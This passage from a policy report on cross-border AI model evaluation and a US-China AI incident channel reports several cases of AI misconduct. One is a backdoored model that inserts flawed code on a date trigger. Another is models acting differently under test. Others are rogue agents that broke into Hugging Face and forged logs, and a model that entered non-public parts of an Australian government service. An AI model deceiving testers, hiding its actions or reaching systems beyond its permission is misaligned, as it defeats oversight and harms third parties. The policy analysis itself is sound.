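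CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later in 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though less capable than the leading American models. Its answers were heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. This breakdown by language would be more useful than an overall score to a Gulf government worried about Chinese censorship.

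CAISI tested the DeepSeek models for hacking ability but not for how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluation also came too late to affect a release, because V3.1 had been public for about six weeks and R1 for eight months.

### The Chinese evaluation initiative

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that led work on the Chinese companies' safety pledge, made China's counter-offer in July 2026. It launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems at AI for Good, the UN conference in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues describe the initiative as a call for organisations worldwide to share their testing abilities and benchmarks. A workshop at the same conference built on benchmarking work by a study group of the ITU, the UN telecoms agency.

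An invitation to build tests together is more inclusive than grading a rival's models against American ones, as CAISI does. It would also let MBZUAI or KAUST take part without their governments joining WAICO. But CAISI has published results, and no one can judge an initiative until it produces some. American officials could also direct Dong's complaint at CAICT, because it answers to the ministry that promotes China's AI industry.

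A shared pool of test questions also has a technical drawback. If developers can see the questions, they can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then score as safer than it is. Testers can publish the method and keep some questions secret, but they would first have to agree on who holds the secret ones.

### Do open weights make checking easier?

Open weights clearly make testing across borders easier in one respect. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its models, and Chinese researchers can repeat the tests on the same files. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-5. Testers can also remove an open model's refusals before measuring its abilities.

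Private companies can run such checks as well. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1's raw weights. Normally, 19% of the programs the model wrote had severe security flaws. When testers told the model that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike suggested that this was a side effect of political training and didn't claim that DeepSeek had planned it. Outsiders could rule out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the cause only because the weights were public.

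Researchers in Abu Dhabi can study a Chinese open model in as much depth as researchers in Washington can, which is one of the few advantages the Gulf states have in checking models. For a closed American model, they have to rely on whatever access the company allows. The largest open models need expensive hardware, however. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one byte each, these alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. G42 can afford that much hardware, though a university department would struggle to.

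Access to the weights still leaves several things out of reach:

- **Hidden triggers.** In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The habit survived standard safety training. A tester who didn't know the trigger could easily miss it.
- **Behavior under test.** A model may still act differently when it recognises a test, as Dong warns.
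- **Later versions.** A good result for Alibaba's Qwen says little about a copy that someone has retrained in Riyadh or São Paulo.
- **Models nobody has released.** A developer's strongest model may stay on its own servers for months, open-weight company or not.

The biggest problem is that a rule delaying dangerous releases depends on testing models before they are published, when outside testers need the developer's invitation. At that stage, Moonshot and DeepSeek control access as tightly as OpenAI does.

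### What rivals can share at low risk

Inviting outsiders to test a model can also reveal secrets. Bucknall and colleagues examined four kinds of safety work and asked whether sharing each could advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | What rivals would share | A danger in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware, or one side builds in a way to cheat |
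| Protocols | Common procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident | Governments bend the standards to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Computers and software for safety research | A rival uses them to build stronger models |
| Evaluations | Methods for testing what a model can do | The method shows how to get more out of a model |

The researchers judged verification and protocols the easier areas. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, so writing one reveals little. Verification checks a claim a developer has already made, which usually reveals less than an open-ended search for a model's abilities. They suggested developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws, which would probably expose any hidden way to cheat.

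Evaluations are harder to share because a good tester has to draw out a model's best performance, and the methods for doing this can also be used to improve models. The prompt "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers in tests, and developers later built the idea into their products. A precise test for hacking ability also gives a government that wants a model with that ability a score to aim for. Sharing tests for bias or false content is much less dangerous.

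Sharing safety technology with an enemy has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods often can't be shared without also giving away capability, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

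The ranking is based on expert judgement, not measurement, and the researchers didn't compare the benefits of the four areas. All the researchers worked at Western institutions, so a Chinese team might rank the risks differently. Beijing could well see inspections of data centres as the most dangerous of the four. The findings suggest that rivals should begin by agreeing on a definition of an AI incident, which wouldn't require either side to reveal secrets.

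### The US–China incident channel

The two governments had little to build on. At their first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American team, while diplomats responsible for North America led the Chinese team. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to that point, and says the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

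Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Chen reported for Reuters that, during the preparations, Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and had floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial (Track 2) dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals. This is unusually direct evidence that Track 2 dialogues can be useful to governments.

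At their Washington summit in late September, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls it AI. The White House said that the two sides had agreed on the new name, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The difference is harmless if the White House uses the term for all AI, but if it means only the most advanced systems, the two governments have agreed to report incidents involving different sets of systems.

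Very little is public about how the channel will work. In remarks the US Treasury released on 11 November, Secretary Bessent promised prompt notice of serious incidents and said the countries would exchange best practices for evaluating models and testing them before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no starting date. By 17 November neither government had said who would staff the channel, what they would report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments had not announced a separate date for that month's talks.

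The missing threshold matters because people can describe the same event in very different ways. In July 2026 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Chen describes nearly 700 rogue agents that forged logs to hide their activity. In the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, a participant apparently referred to the same event but described it as a breach by OpenAI researchers who were testing unreleased models. An official might report the event to Beijing within the hour if it were described as the work of rogue agents, but leave it to the company if it were described as a test that went wrong.

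If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese engineers would see an attack from American servers. American officials could quickly send a message explaining that a company had lost control of its software, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The channel would work better if the officials could back their account with evidence, such as the tamper-evident records that Dong recommends.

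Washington and Moscow set up their Cold War hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other of unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. A channel is also of little use if one side does not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI channel has begun in calmer conditions, and the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

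### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he named no particular rule. Xi's speech to the same session was mostly about growth. He wanted industries to adopt more AI and promised $20 million for regional cooperation.

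In his meeting with Trump, Xi asked the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches.

The contrast was smaller than it looked. In early September China had signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed G20 text that discourages rules written specifically for AI. Within a day of his speech, Trump said that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). His two statements are compatible if he wants the two governments to warn each other about accidents but doesn't want an international body to restrict American companies. On that reading,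 his objection to regulation would apply to a joint rule on releasing open-weight models but not to the incident channel.

### What Europe and the Gulf gain and lose

Every other country benefits if the channel stops an accident from becoming a conflict between the two powers. Supporters of a two-party arrangement can also argue that American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the most capable models, and that two governments can agree on a threshold faster than thirty can.

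But several of the known incidents affected countries outside the new channel. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Chen mentions a swarm of OpenAI agents that took over a German website in the spring. The September statements contain no promise to warn third countries such as Australia and Germany.

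They also lose influence over the definitions. In May Bessent said the United States would put its own "best practices" and values into AI safety, "and then roll those out to the world", according to Lawder. The EU can resist that better than the Gulf states because it has its own reporting duties for the most powerful models and a market that American companies want to keep. Britain has testers whom Washington respects. The Gulf governments have chips and data centres, but they do not belong to the network of institutes and have no comparable record of testing.

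China's foreign ministry still advocates a central role for the UN, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the treatment of open-source models and the inclusion of other countries among the questions the dialogue has to settle.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a model for bringing in the others. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify other countries if an accident on its territory might affect them. The duty applies whenever the harm could cross a border, whoever built the reactor. The AI channel, as Bessent describes it, covers incidents involving each country's own models. If humain-m3, a Saudi model built on Chinese weights and running on American chips,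 caused an accident in Jordan, it is unclear whether Washington or Beijing would have to report it.
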